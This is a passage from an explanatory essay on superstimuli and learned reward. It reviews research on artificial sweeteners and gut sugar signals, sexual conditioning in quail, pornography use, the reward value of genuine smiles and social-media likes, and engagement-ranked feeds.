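The first step of the mouse pathway appears to exist in people. Buchanan and colleagues grew small pieces of intestinal lining in the lab from one human donor's tissue. The pieces released glutamate in response to sucrose and MDG but not to sucralose. Testing whether that signal changes what people like requires varying sweetness and calories independently.

Dana Small, a neuroscientist who studies taste and reward, has separated taste from nutrition in experiments with several colleagues. In a 2013 study with Ivan de Araujo, volunteers spent several days drinking two new flavours, one of which contained 112.5 kilocalories of maltodextrin, a nearly tasteless carbohydrate that the gut breaks down into glucose. The volunteers didn't notice the maltodextrin, but they came to like the flavour that had contained it slightly more than the other. The researchers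 then scanned the volunteers' brains while they drank both flavours without calories.

The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded more strongly to the calorie-paired flavour in people whose blood sugar had risen more after drinking it. So in people, as in mice, what follows a taste can change the brain's response to it. The pairing had a small effect on how much people said they liked the flavour, and their liking was unrelated to the accumbens response, so pleasantness ratings alone would miss part of what people learn.

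In 2017 Small's group varied the sweetness of drinks with sucralose and their calories with maltodextrin. Some lower-calorie drinks led to greater liking and stronger brain responses than higher-calorie ones, so more calories did not reliably produce more reward. The body also burned the carbohydrate more readily when a drink's sweetness matched its calories. Sweetness therefore seems to influence how the body processes the calories that follow, an effect that neither a pure cue view nor a simple correction model includes.

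A third study, from 2020, comes closest to testing whether a sweetener loses its appeal. Forty-five healthy volunteers each had seven drinks over about ten days, and the drinks contained sucralose, sucrose, or sucralose with maltodextrin, depending on the group. Only the combination weakened the brain's response to sweet taste, whereas sucralose alone should have weakened it most if sweetness loses value when no sugar follows. The combination group also became less sensitive to insulin, the hormone that clears sugar from the blood, which suggests that the drinks disturbed their metabolism rather than taught them that sweetness came without calories. Seven drinks may be too few to undo a lifetime in which sweetness usually came with sugar, but the result doesn't support the correction view.

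### What a single sweetened drink does

Most recent imaging studies test how one drink affects appetite. Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues (2025), in *Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation*, gave 75 young adults sucralose, equally sweet sucrose and plain water on different days. Blood flow in the hypothalamus was higher after sucralose than after sucrose or water. Participants were hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, but not hungrier than after water. A university press release, *Calorie-free sweeteners can disrupt the brain's appetite signals* (Abrams, 2025), describes sucralose as increasing appetite, especially in people with obesity. But the comparison with water suggests that the hunger ratings differed because sucrose reduced hunger, not because sucralose increased it.

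A newer trial did not find the difference in the hypothalamus. In *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, Smeets, Veit and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 healthy adults on six days each, before and after they drank half a litre of water or of a lemon-lime drink sweetened with sucrose (25 grams), sucralose, stevia, monk fruit, or allulose with stevia. The six drinks did not differ in their effect on blood flow in the hypothalamus. Half an hour after the drink, blood flow in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area that supplies dopamine, was about 8 per cent lower with sucrose than with water, sucralose or monk fruit.

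The dose may explain the disagreement, since many earlier studies that found effects in the hypothalamus used 75 grams of sugar. The participants were also all of healthy weight, whereas the 2025 trial included people with obesity. The food-ingredients company Tate & Lyle made the drinks and employed one of the researchers, although the team did its main analyses without knowing which drink was which.

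By contrast, *Impacts of Acute Sucralose and Glucose on Brain Activity during Food Decisions* reports an experiment in which people offered somewhat less money for food about an hour after drinking sucralose than after drinking water, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Brain regions that normally react to food cues such as pictures were also less active after sucralose.

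Sucralose has increased, decreased or not changed signs of appetite, depending on the study. Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about what the innate reward is attached to. Hunger after a drink reflects how much the body still needs, while the correction view is about whether the taste becomes less attractive over many drinks. A person could remain hungry after every diet cola and still like the next one just as much.

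### Why people keep buying diet drinks

One reason people buy diet drinks for decades, while mice abandon a sweetener within two days, is that their alternatives differ. Tan's mice could have as much sugar as they wanted. Someone who is avoiding sugar is choosing between a diet drink and water, and mice also choose sweetener over water.

In the earlier figures, the sweetness of a cola is worth 10 and the gut signal adds 5, so ordinary cola is worth 15 and diet cola 10. A person who wants to lose weight might subtract 8 for the calories, which lowers ordinary cola to 7 and makes diet cola the preferred drink. The person has to know which drink is which, and labels may also affect how the drinks taste. Sales of diet drinks are therefore compatible with a gut that detects sugar, because the reasons for buying them can outweigh the value that the gut signal adds to sugar.

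People also give the check confusing evidence. They often have a diet drink with a meal, so glucose from the bread or rice arrives in the gut soon after the sweet taste. Most people who use sweeteners also still eat sugar. If the two taste alike, what people learn about one will carry over to the other, as it did when Duriez's simulated rats learned about sodium and lithium through a shared salty taste. If two in three sweet drinks contained sugar, a learner who couldn't tell them apart would come to expect each to contain two-thirds as much sugar as a sugared drink, so the sweetener would keep much of the value it gained by tasting like sugar.

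This may limit how far the mouse results apply outside the laboratory. Tan's mice had food available throughout and still learned to tell the bottles apart, so a mixed diet alone does not prevent learning. But they had only two drinks, each with a consistent effect, and nothing else sweet. Someone who drinks several brands, with and without sugar, at different times of day would find it much harder to learn which drink has which effect. People may therefore behave differently from the mice even if the underlying biology is similar.

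Tan and colleagues note that sweeteners have done very little to reduce sugar consumption in more than four decades on the market, and they attribute this to the missing gut signal. Price, habit and advertising could also explain it. Smeets and colleagues, reviewing earlier trials, find no good evidence that exposure to sweetness makes people want more of it, though sweeteners didn't put people off sweetness in those trials either. They add that drinks with calorie-free sweeteners have about the same effect as water on energy intake and weight.

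Tan and colleagues propose a new kind of sweetener that would act on both the tongue and the gut pathway. Allulose, a sugar with very little usable energy, already has one of sugar's later effects. In the trial by Smeets and colleagues, the drink with allulose and stevia slowed stomach emptying about as much as sucrose did, without raising blood glucose or insulin. A sweetener that also activated SGLT1 would allow a stricter test in people than any sweetener now on sale. If people came to like it as much as sugar and still did months later, the gut signal would be enough to sustain the reward. If they liked it at first but gradually returned to sugar, without knowing which they were drinking, some later signal would have to be correcting the reward.

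## Sexual images and dummies: whether a cue can stand in for a partner

A mouse's gut detects sugar within seconds of a drink, but a male bird gets no immediate sign of whether he has fertilised an egg, and the chicks hatch weeks later, if at all. Any check on a sexual cue must therefore rely on something closer in time to mating, such as the feel of a partner's body or how the partner behaves.

### Turkeys and a model head

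Male turkeys will court a female's head without a body. *Stimulus Determinants of Sexual Behavior in the Male Japanese Quail* (Otis, 1968) describes how Martin Schein and E. B. Hale fixed such a head 30 to 38 centimetres above the floor. Males displayed to it, approached it and made correctly aimed mounting movements. They also courted a headless body but rarely tried to mount it. Male chickens needed both head and body.

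The head's colour, size, shape, texture and finer details contributed about equally to its effect. Its position also mattered. Hale found that four-week-old males treated with androgen, a male sex hormone, courted a head 13 centimetres above the floor but attacked one at 30 centimetres. These experiments show that the head can act as a surrogate for a female in triggering courtship, but they have not shown that it is a superstimulus, because they don't show that males prefer it to a live female.

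The turkey's head is only partly an innate sexual cue. Hale and Schein (1959), in *The effect of early social experience on male sexual behaviour*, gave young turkeys androgen so that they would court within weeks of hatching. Some grew up in groups, some out of sight of other turkeys, and some in a group first and then alone. Of the eight isolated males that eventually performed the complete copulatory movements, seven did so in their first test with a suitable object, so they had not needed to learn the movements. But early experience strongly affected which object triggered them. Given a choice, birds with early company mostly courted the head, while those raised alone mostly courted the experimenter's hand.

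Otis found that separation from females also affected what male Japanese quail would court. Of the normally raised males that responded to stuffed models, 70 per cent courted only one of the seven. Among males that had lived with females until just before sexual maturity and then in all-male groups, 62 per cent of those that responded courted three or more. Like Seitz's isolated cichlid, which courted a silvery ball, the separated quail were less selective than normally raised ones.

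### A towelling dummy

Quail can also learn to court an object that has no innate sexual cues. Köksal, Kumru and Domjan (2017), in *Resistance to Extinction and Psychopathology*, showed 39 male quail a terrycloth object, an upright cylinder on a horizontal pad, for 30 seconds before letting in a female for five minutes. After 30 such trials, all the males spent more time near the object, and 20 had copulated with it. The researchers then presented the object without a female for another 30 trials and compared these 20 males with the 19 that had only approached it.

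| Average per trial without a female | Males that copulated with the object | Males that only approached it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds near the object, first trial | 23 | 9.3 |
| Seconds near the object, last trial | 26 | 2.2 |
| Copulatory contacts, first trial | 1.2 | 0 |
| Copulatory contacts, last trial | 3.7 | 0 |

The object was a learned cue. Twelve other males encountered the object and a female at least 35 minutes apart, and they hardly approached the object. The comparison in the table is slightly circular, however. Seven of the 20 males first copulated with the object after the females had stopped appearing, so the researchers had sorted these birds partly by the persistence they wanted to explain.

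An earlier experiment suggests why some males persisted. *An animal model of fetishism* (Köksal, Domjan and colleagues, 2004) found that males did not keep responding when a light signalled the female, or when the object signalled food. They persisted only if they copulated with the object. The researchers propose that copulating with it is itself rewarding, so each trial strengthens the attraction even though no female follows. If so, the innate reward comes from the act or the contact, and the bird learns to value whatever object provides it.

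The 2017 experiment also tested whether the object was rewarding, which the gull experiments did not. In the trials without a female, a flashing light came on just before the object appeared. Males that copulated with the object came to approach the light about as strongly as 17 other males for which the light had signalled a real female. When the light and the object appeared at separate times, males did not learn to approach the light. The object could therefore replace a female as the reward that made a new signal attractive to these birds.

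It is less clear whether the object could replace a female in other ways. Köksal and colleagues report seeing males copulate with it even when a live female was available. In *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System*, males that had come to copulate with the object were slower and less efficient at mating with a real female while it was present. Slower mating does not by itself mean fewer fertilised eggs. Köksal, Kumru and colleagues (2021) found that copulation with the object increased once it was no longer followed by a female, but only in males that had no contact with females in their home cages. Males with such contact also kept copulating with the object, so a lack of females can explain the increase but not why the behaviour persisted.

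The quail results fit the learned-concept view's prediction that a surrogate gains or keeps value if it keeps providing the innate reward. They give little support to the idea that the absence of a real partner limits the surrogate's value. It remains unexplained why only about half the males copulated with the object.

### Arousal by images

People who call pornography a superstimulus often claim that sexual images cause arousal, exaggerate natural cues, and replace sex with partners. The evidence that they cause arousal is strong. *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines* on compulsive sexual behaviour summarise studies in which explicit material increased activity in healthy people's amygdala, ventral striatum and anterior cingulate cortex, regions involved in reward and motivation.

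Brain activity alone does not show that an image is rewarding. Better evidence comes from testing whether the image can make something else attractive, as Kampa, Krikova and colleagues (2026) did in *Persistent appetitive memory in problematic pornography users*. Heterosexual men learned that one geometric shape often preceded a pornographic picture, another a picture of money and a third a picture from a computer game, while a fourth preceded nothing. Pornographic pictures produced the strongest learning, both in men with problematic use and in other users. The men had picked their favourite images beforehand, and each money picture was worth only 50 cents, so the result doesn't show that sexual images are stronger than other rewards in general.

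It is harder to say how much of an image's appeal is innate, because adults have a lifetime of experience with other people, and many have also masturbated while looking at images. Kampa and colleagues describe sexual gratification as the reward that makes a website, a device or even a room attractive. An image could acquire value in the same way, with orgasm acting somewhat like the glucose signal from a mouse's gut, a later event that confirms the value of an earlier cue. Masturbation can produce orgasm without a partner, just as MDG activates the gut's glucose sensor without providing energy. So the correction view would not predict that pornography loses its appeal merely because no partner appears.

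### Exaggeration and novelty

The claim that sexual images exceed natural cues has less support. Köksal and colleagues list studies of baboons' sexual swellings and women's augmented breasts among the research on supernormal stimuli. A 2013 study on their list, by Paul Morris and colleagues, compared women walking in high heels with the same women in flat shoes. Viewers saw the walkers only as moving points of light and found the walk in heels more attractive. Heels appear to exaggerate features of a typical female walk, such as short steps and hip movement.

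In 2008, Piotr Sorokowski and Bogusław Pawłowski varied leg length in pictures of a man and a woman. People rated legs about 5 per cent longer than average as more attractive, but much longer legs as less attractive, so exaggeration helped only up to a point. This resembles the peak-shift calculation for patches of different redness, in which the response peaked just beyond the rewarded value and then declined.

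Both experiments measured ratings of attractiveness, not arousal or the effort people would make to see the image again. They also compared one picture or film with another. A pornographic image may exaggerate some visible features, but it lacks a partner's smell and touch and does not respond to the viewer. To show that the image is a superstimulus overall, researchers would need to compare it with a real partner.

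A website can also exaggerate novelty by showing a viewer more unfamiliar people in an hour than anyone would ordinarily meet in that time. In the 1990s, Eric Koukounas and Ray Over repeatedly showed men the same erotic film. The men's arousal declined, then recovered when a different film began. Habituation to a particular film explains this pattern better than a check that reduces the value of films in general when no partner follows. No partner followed the new film either, so under such a check it should not have restored arousal.

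*The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* reports that when heterosexual men judged women's attractiveness, familiar women stood out less to them if they were sexually aroused. Novelty may also matter more to some people. In an experiment by Paula Banca and colleagues, men with compulsive sexual behaviour preferred new sexual images more strongly than other men did. But a preference for novelty could also lead someone to seek new partners, so it is not evidence that images are better than partners.

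### Wanting an image and responding to it

*Ventral Striatal Reactivity in Compulsive Sexual Behaviors* (Gola and Draps, 2018) reviews a 2017 study in which Mateusz Gola and colleagues separated the anticipation of an image from the response to seeing it. They scanned 28 heterosexual men seeking treatment for problematic pornography use and 24 other men. The men saw symbols indicating whether they could earn an erotic picture or money by responding quickly, and the reward came afterwards.

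Compared with the other men, those seeking treatment had a stronger response in the ventral striatum to symbols that predicted erotic pictures, but not to symbols that predicted money. The two groups did not differ in their response to the pictures themselves. Men whose brains responded more to the symbols for erotic pictures than to those for money also worked harder to see the pictures, used more pornography each week and had more severe symptoms.

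*Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior* (2025) interprets this as a difference in "wanting" rather than "liking". A study led by Valerie Voon supports the distinction. According to *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* (2026), men with compulsive sexual behaviour reported more desire in response to explicit videos than other men did, but no more liking.

If this interpretation is right, the men seeking treatment were unusual in how much a learned signal of sexual images attracted them, not in their innate reaction to the images. In this they resembled the sign-tracking rats that were drawn to a lever. But striatal activity doesn't measure pleasure, and a sample of 52 men could miss a modest difference in the response to pictures. Voon's group did find a stronger striatal response to sexual videos. The studies also cannot show whether heavy use caused the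 difference or men who already responded strongly to such signals became heavy users.

### The dispute over addiction

The World Health Organization's ICD-11 classifies compulsive sexual behaviour disorder as an impulse-control disorder, not an addiction. The criteria that Gola and Draps describe require at least six months of symptoms such as neglecting other obligations, failing repeatedly to cut down and continuing despite harm. The behaviour must also cause significant distress or impair the person's life. Frequent pornography use is not enough for a diagnosis. According to Kampa and colleagues, up to 80 per cent of men in surveys report regular use, while one recent survey put problematic use at about 5 per cent.

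Kampa and colleagues argue that problematic pornography use should count as a behavioural addiction. They taught men that one shape predicted pornographic pictures, then showed the shapes without pictures, both soon afterwards and about a week later. The 23 men with problematic use still rated the pornography shape more favourably, relative to a control shape, than the 35 other users did. They also sweated more in response to it and had more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps evaluate rewards. Lasting memory for the signals of a reward is central to theories of addiction.

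The effect was only partly specific to pornography, since the men with problematic use also sweated more in response to the money shape a week later. In *Enhanced conditioning and disrupted extinction processes*, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025) compared 32 men with compulsive sexual behaviour to 31 others and found a more general effect. The affected men still gave high ratings to signals of both money and erotic pictures after the rewards had stopped. This could reflect a broader tendency to value signals of reward, rather than an addiction to one kind of stimulus.

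The systematic review *Striatal Neural Processing of Sexual Cues in Problematic Pornography Use* found that only some studies show stronger striatal responses in people with problematic use. An EEG study of 122 men and women by Nicole Prause and colleagues found weaker brain responses in such people, according to the *World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*. Critics also question whether pornography produces tolerance and withdrawal, and warn against treating ordinary behaviour as illness. Joshua Grubbs and other researchers have found that people who morally disapprove of pornography are more likely to consider themselves addicted, even at similar levels of use.

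This dispute matters for diagnosis and treatment, but settling it would not show what the innate reward is attached to, because people can also become addicted to things that exaggerate no natural object, such as slot machines. In the study by Kampa and colleagues, men kept responding to a shape after the picture it had predicted stopped appearing. This does not show whether images lose value when no partner follows, because the study removed the picture, whereas the quail experiments removed the partner that an object had predicted.

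### Whether pornography replaces partnered sex

A diary study by Marie-Pier Vaillancourt-Morel and colleagues tests whether pornography replaces sex with a partner from day to day. According to Goruk's summary in *Torn about porn*, members of 217 couples completed a survey every night for 35 days. Couples were more likely to have sex on days when women used more pornography than usual. When men used more than usual, couples were less likely to have sex if the man's partner was female, but more likely if his partner was male. None of these differences carried over to the next day.

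The lower likelihood for men with female partners is consistent with pornography replacing sex, but a man may also use pornography because his partner is away, ill or uninterested that day. A survey completed at bedtime doesn't show which came first. Couples may watch pornography together before sex, which could explain some of the positive associations.

Comparisons between people are even harder to interpret. Suppose someone with low desire uses no pornography and has sex four times a month. Someone with high desire would have sex nine times a month without pornography, but uses it ten times and has sex only seven times as a result. The pornography user still has more sex, although pornography has replaced some of it. Such differences in desire might help explain why, as *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* notes, people who use more pornography also tend to have more sexual partners. Lacking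 a partner can push the correlation the other way, because it can make people more likely to use pornography even when pornography hasn't replaced a partner.

*Associations Between Pornography Consumption, Sexual Flexibility, and Sexual Functioning Among Austrian Adults* found no correlation between pornography use and the frequency of partnered sex among women, and a weak negative correlation of −0.14 among men. The correlation among men accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in how often they had partnered sex, and it could arise because pornography replaces partnered sex or because men without a partner use more pornography.

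A study that follows the same people can remove some of these confounds. Sommet and Berent surveyed more than 100,000 young French speakers, including over 4,000 heterosexual couples, between 2015 and 2017. Let S be a partner's sexual satisfaction, P the frequency of pornography use, a everything about the couple that stays constant, and e everything else that varies. Then

S = a + bP + e,

and the change between two surveys is

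ΔS = bΔP + Δe.

The constant a has disappeared, so a lasting difference in religion or temperament cannot explain the result. In *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance*, b was −0.23 for men's use and indistinguishable from zero for women's, so when men's use increased, their partners' satisfaction tended to fall. But a new illness or a worsening relationship could have caused both changes, and the study measured satisfaction rather than how often the couple had sex.

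Dissatisfaction may also lead to pornography use. *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions* describes a study of 1,052 Dutch adolescents, who were surveyed three times. Pornography use predicted lower sexual satisfaction later, and lower satisfaction predicted more use.

Evidence from national trends is also disputed. *The Sex Recession*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a US group that promotes marriage, argues that phones, social media, pornography and gaming gave young adults fewer chances to form relationships. It also cites research that emphasises declines in relationships and drinking. Lehmiller (2020), in *1 in 3 Young Men Report Not Having Sex*, discusses US survey data from 4,291 men and 5,213 women between 2000 and 2018 and concludes that changes in pornography use do not appear to explain the rise in sexual inactivity.

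Sexual cues rarely replace sex with a partner completely among couples who live together. Fewer than 1 per cent of married or cohabiting heterosexual Americans report no sex in the past year, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Is the Sex Recession Turning Into a Great Sex Depression*. Cues could still lead couples to have sex less often, or affect whether people find a partner.

Having a partner doesn't usually end pornography use. *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses* surveyed young people in the UK who had used pornography in the past year. Among those in relationships, 25.0 per cent used it alone and in secret at least weekly but not almost daily, and 5.6 per cent did so almost daily. The figures for single people were 29.1 and 13.9 per cent. These figures understate total use among people in relationships, because some also used it with their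 partner's knowledge.

The best test of whether pornography replaces partnered sex would be to reduce access to it for reasons unrelated to people's relationships, then measure whether they had more partnered sex. Age-verification laws in 25 US states led prominent sites to block local users, but Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated*, found that total time on adult sites fell by only about 10 per cent. Of every 100 hours previously spent on the top sites, 50 remained available on sites that ignored the laws, 30 continued through software that hides a user's location, and 10 moved to sites without restrictions. Such a small reduction would make any effect on partnered sex hard to detect. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States 2026* (2026) says that studies that follow people over time are still badly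 needed.

### What a preference for partners would show

People can respond strongly to an image shown alone and still prefer a partner when they have a choice. Male quail, for example, copulate as readily with a natural head and neck on an artificial body as with a complete stuffed female when each appears alone, but they prefer the complete female when they can choose between the two.

For people, the choice also depends on effort. Finding a partner takes time and risks rejection, while pornography is available at once. Frequent use of pornography, like frequent use of diet drinks, therefore need not mean that a person prefers it to the real thing.

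A preference for partners over images would count against the claim that images are more attractive overall, but it would not refute the cue view. A partner provides touch, smell, warmth and responsive movement as well as visible cues, so a person rewarded only by cues should often prefer the partner too. The learned-concept view makes a more distinctive prediction, that people would prefer someone who actually desires them to an equally convincing performance of desire. To test this, researchers need to keep the sensory cues the same while changing what people believe about them. They can do this more easily with pictures than with partners, for instance by labelling some pictures as AI-generated.

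## Likes, praise and ranked feeds: what social rewards respond to

People also have to tell sincere responses from performed ones in ordinary conversation, where a smile may show pleasure or only politeness. The drive for approval could respond to the sign itself, such as a smile or a word of praise. It could instead respond to the other person's actual good opinion of you, or to standing, meaning the help and influence that approval presumably brought our ancestors. In small groups that met face to face, all three usually occurred together. Photographs, heart icons and chatbots can supply the sign without the other two. "Approval signal" here means an observable sign that a person is pleased, when that sign serves as a reward.

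### What a smile is worth

In 2011 the psychologists Danielle Shore and Erin Heerey measured how much money students would give up to see a genuine smile rather than a polite one. Both smiles lift the corners of the mouth, but only the genuine one also tightens the muscle around the eye. The students played heads or tails against four photographed opponents and won 2 pence whenever their choice matched the opponent's. Two opponents marked each win with a genuine smile and two with a polite one. The computer fixed how often each opponent paid, whatever the student chose. After a learning phase, the students saw the opponents in pairs and picked which one to play.

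When two opponents who smiled genuinely and two who smiled politely all paid equally often, 36 students picked the genuine smilers in about 37 of 60 choices. Shore and Heerey then made one opponent of each kind pay on 80 per cent of turns and the other on 70 per cent, and estimated how much smiles and money influenced the choices. The difference between a genuine and a polite smile influenced choices 1.75 times as much as a ten-point difference in the chance of winning, so it was worth 17.5 points, or 0.35 pence a turn. A student should therefore have been indifferent between a polite smiler who paid 80 per cent of the time and a genuine smiler who paid 62.5 per cent.

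Both smiles meant that the student had won 2 pence, so the genuine smile gave no extra information about the game. If students found any upturned mouth equally rewarding, they would have valued the two smiles equally. Instead, they favoured the genuine smile, which is better evidence of pleasure. But they were still responding to a cue. The smiles were photographs of actors, who had produced the genuine ones by imagining a happy occasion, and nobody in the game was pleased with the student.

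An earlier experiment in the series suggests that the smile alone did not account for the preference. Shore and Heerey varied both the opponent, a photographed person or computer, and the signal for a win, a green tick or a smile (shown on the computer's screen when the opponent was a computer). Out of 60 choices, students picked the smiling person 18.3 times on average, the computer with the smile 14.3 times, the person with the tick 13.7 times and the computer with the tick 13.6 times. Shore and Heerey conclude that people prefer social feedback, but students chose the computer with the smile only slightly more often than the opponents with ticks, so most of the preference depended on a smile and a human opponent appearing together.

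Heerey, Clerke and colleagues (2024), in *The subjective value of genuine smiles guides real-world social behaviour*, repeated the game with 309 students and added opponents who kept a neutral face. Their model gives the probability of choosing the face on the left as

P = exp(θ) / (1 + exp(θ)),

where θ adds up the differences between the two faces, each multiplied by the weight the student gives it. The average weights were 1.042 for a genuine smile and 0.665 for each cent of expected winnings. Suppose the left face smiles genuinely but pays 0.4 cents less per turn than a neutral face on the right. Then θ is 1.042 − 0.4 × 0.665, or 0.776, and a student with average weights would choose the smiling face 68 per cent of the time. Individual students varied widely around these averages.

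The value of the smiles also spread to the people who had smiled. In a later task, the students searched for a new face among distractors, and all the faces had neutral expressions. They searched more slowly when one of the distractors was someone who had smiled genuinely in the game. The learned-concept view predicts this slowing, but the slowing also resembles sign-tracking in rats. The task measured attention, so it doesn't show whether the students valued the person or the face as a signal.

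The students also talked to a stranger for five minutes on a video call. They returned 72 per cent of the stranger's genuine smiles and 57 per cent of the polite ones, and were about half a second quicker to return the genuine ones. An earlier study of conversations, *Predictive and Reactive Mechanisms in Smile Reciprocity*, found that people began returning many of their partner's genuine smiles before those smiles appeared, but almost none of the polite ones. Students for whom smiles had counted more in the game returned the stranger's genuine smiles faster, though the correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in speed. Strangers rated the conversation more highly when the students returned their smiles quickly. So the response to photographs is somewhat related to how people treat a partner who really is pleased. Heerey and colleagues don't know how smiles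 get their value, but suggest that babies may learn it from the good things that accompany a parent's smile.

### Likes and the timing of posts

People aren't born responding to a heart icon, so they must learn to value likes. A like might still come to work as a reward, as a smile does. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, using a model first developed for animals pressing levers. An animal that earns food at a high rate presses sooner, because it misses more food with each minute it waits. If likes are rewards, people who have been getting more of them should post again sooner.

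The model balances two costs. Posting in quick succession takes effort, and waiting means going without likes. Suppose that the effort cost of waiting τ days between posts is C/τ, and the cost of waiting is R̄τ, where R̄ is the average rate of reward the person has come to expect. The total is lowest when

τ = √(C/R̄).

If C is 16 and R̄ is 1, the best interval is four days. If R̄ rises to 1.5, the best interval falls to about 3.3 days. In the full model, the person learns the interval rather than calculating it. After each post, they compare the likes they got with what they expected, then adjust both the expected rate and the interval.

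Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people have less chance of earning money from a following. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which each person posts at a steady rate. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap before the next post was about eight hours, or 18 per cent, shorter on Instagram and 8 to 18 per cent shorter on the forums.

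Such data can't establish that likes caused the faster posting. Someone on holiday, for example, may post more often and also get more likes because their photographs are better. Lindström's team therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The likes supposedly came from other participants, but the researchers set the number at random, between 0 and 9 per post in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

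The participants received likes for memes that no one had actually approved of, but they presumably believed the likes were real. They would have behaved the same way whether they cared about the number on the screen, being liked, or entertaining people who seemed to enjoy their posts.

Standing may matter too. Likes had less effect on people with more Instagram followers, both on Instagram itself and in the experiment. Lindström and colleagues suggest that such people get used to likes, but one more like also adds less to the standing of someone with a large following. On the forums, there was preliminary evidence that people's responses to their own likes depended on how many likes other users received. A reward attached only to the sign shouldn't depend on other people's totals. An experimenter could separate the possibilities by keeping the number of likes constant and varying who sent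 them and who could see them.

### Feeds as a search for superstimuli

*Irresistible by Design*, an essay on AI companions, calls social media a supernormal stimulus because it provides approval that is faster, more frequent and easier to count than the approval people get from ordinary socializing. The essay offers no measurements to support this. The way platforms choose what to show is a better reason to expect superstimuli on social media.

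According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, people on a platform like Twitter, now X, write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred. The platform removes illegal material, picks candidate posts for each user and ranks them by predicted engagement, meaning the probability that the user will like, repost, reply to or linger on each one. It ranks them this way because it earns money from advertising and so benefits when people keep using it. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten such actions.

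A post's score is roughly the sum of the predicted probabilities that a user will like it, reply to it and so on, each multiplied by a weight. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's photograph and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.027 = 0.127. A provocative remark with a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so it appears above the photograph.

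Tinbergen had to guess which features of a gull's head mattered and paint them on cardboard. A ranking system can work without such guesses because it tests an enormous number of posts that people made for their own reasons and promotes those that hold attention. People who want an audience then copy the successful posts, so more of the next posts are like them. This resembles the selection that made cuckoo chicks such effective beggars, but it takes days instead of generations.

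Ranking posts by engagement favours those that are valuable to the user, but it favours raw pull on attention much more if pull varies more than value. Suppose a post's engagement is the sum of its value and its pull, which are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 3. On average, the most engaging of 1,000 posts will then be about 1.0 above the mean in value and 9.2 above it in pull. The most valuable post would be about 3.2 above the mean in value. The ranked feed is therefore better than a random selection, but much less good than it could be.

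### What people say they want to see

Asking users which posts they want is one way to help separate a post's value from its pull. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

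| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users' engagement with political tweets didn't match their stated preferences, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the ones the ranking system chose. This is evidence against the view that feeds consist mainly of things users don't want. Twitter's own trials had also found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with an unranked one, as we would expect if the ranked feed were a superstimulus. Neither result compares the ranked feed with time spent among friends.

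The findings about anger suggest that feeds use more than the drive for approval. Milli and colleagues discuss a proposal by William Brady and others that people evolved to attend to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that ranking systems exploit this. A hostile remark about opponents may once have been a useful warning, and attending to it doesn't mean enjoying it or wanting more.

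When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what the person said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But most of the fall came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So what people say they want is not a simple guide to what is good for them or for others. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, and the engagement system had picked half of them.

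In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking system amplified correlated slightly negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was mostly among Democrats (−0.23). The correlation for Republicans was −0.04, and slightly positive in a replication.

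People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies didn't, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. One explanation is that people reply to posts they object to, and the system then shows them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this directly, and their data on individual engagement come from 961 actions by 149 people. If the explanation is right, likes are a better guide to what people value than replies, which show what provokes them, although a ranking system may give replies far more weight.

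### How a longer visit can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. A guest who emptied it may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping someone will take them away. The host would be right to refill a bowl of salad.

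Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. While the considered self is interested, each item is worth v̄ on average. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Whatever it wants, there is a probability p that the item's pull makes the impulsive self go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The expected length of a visit, T, and its expected value to the considered self, S, are

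T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

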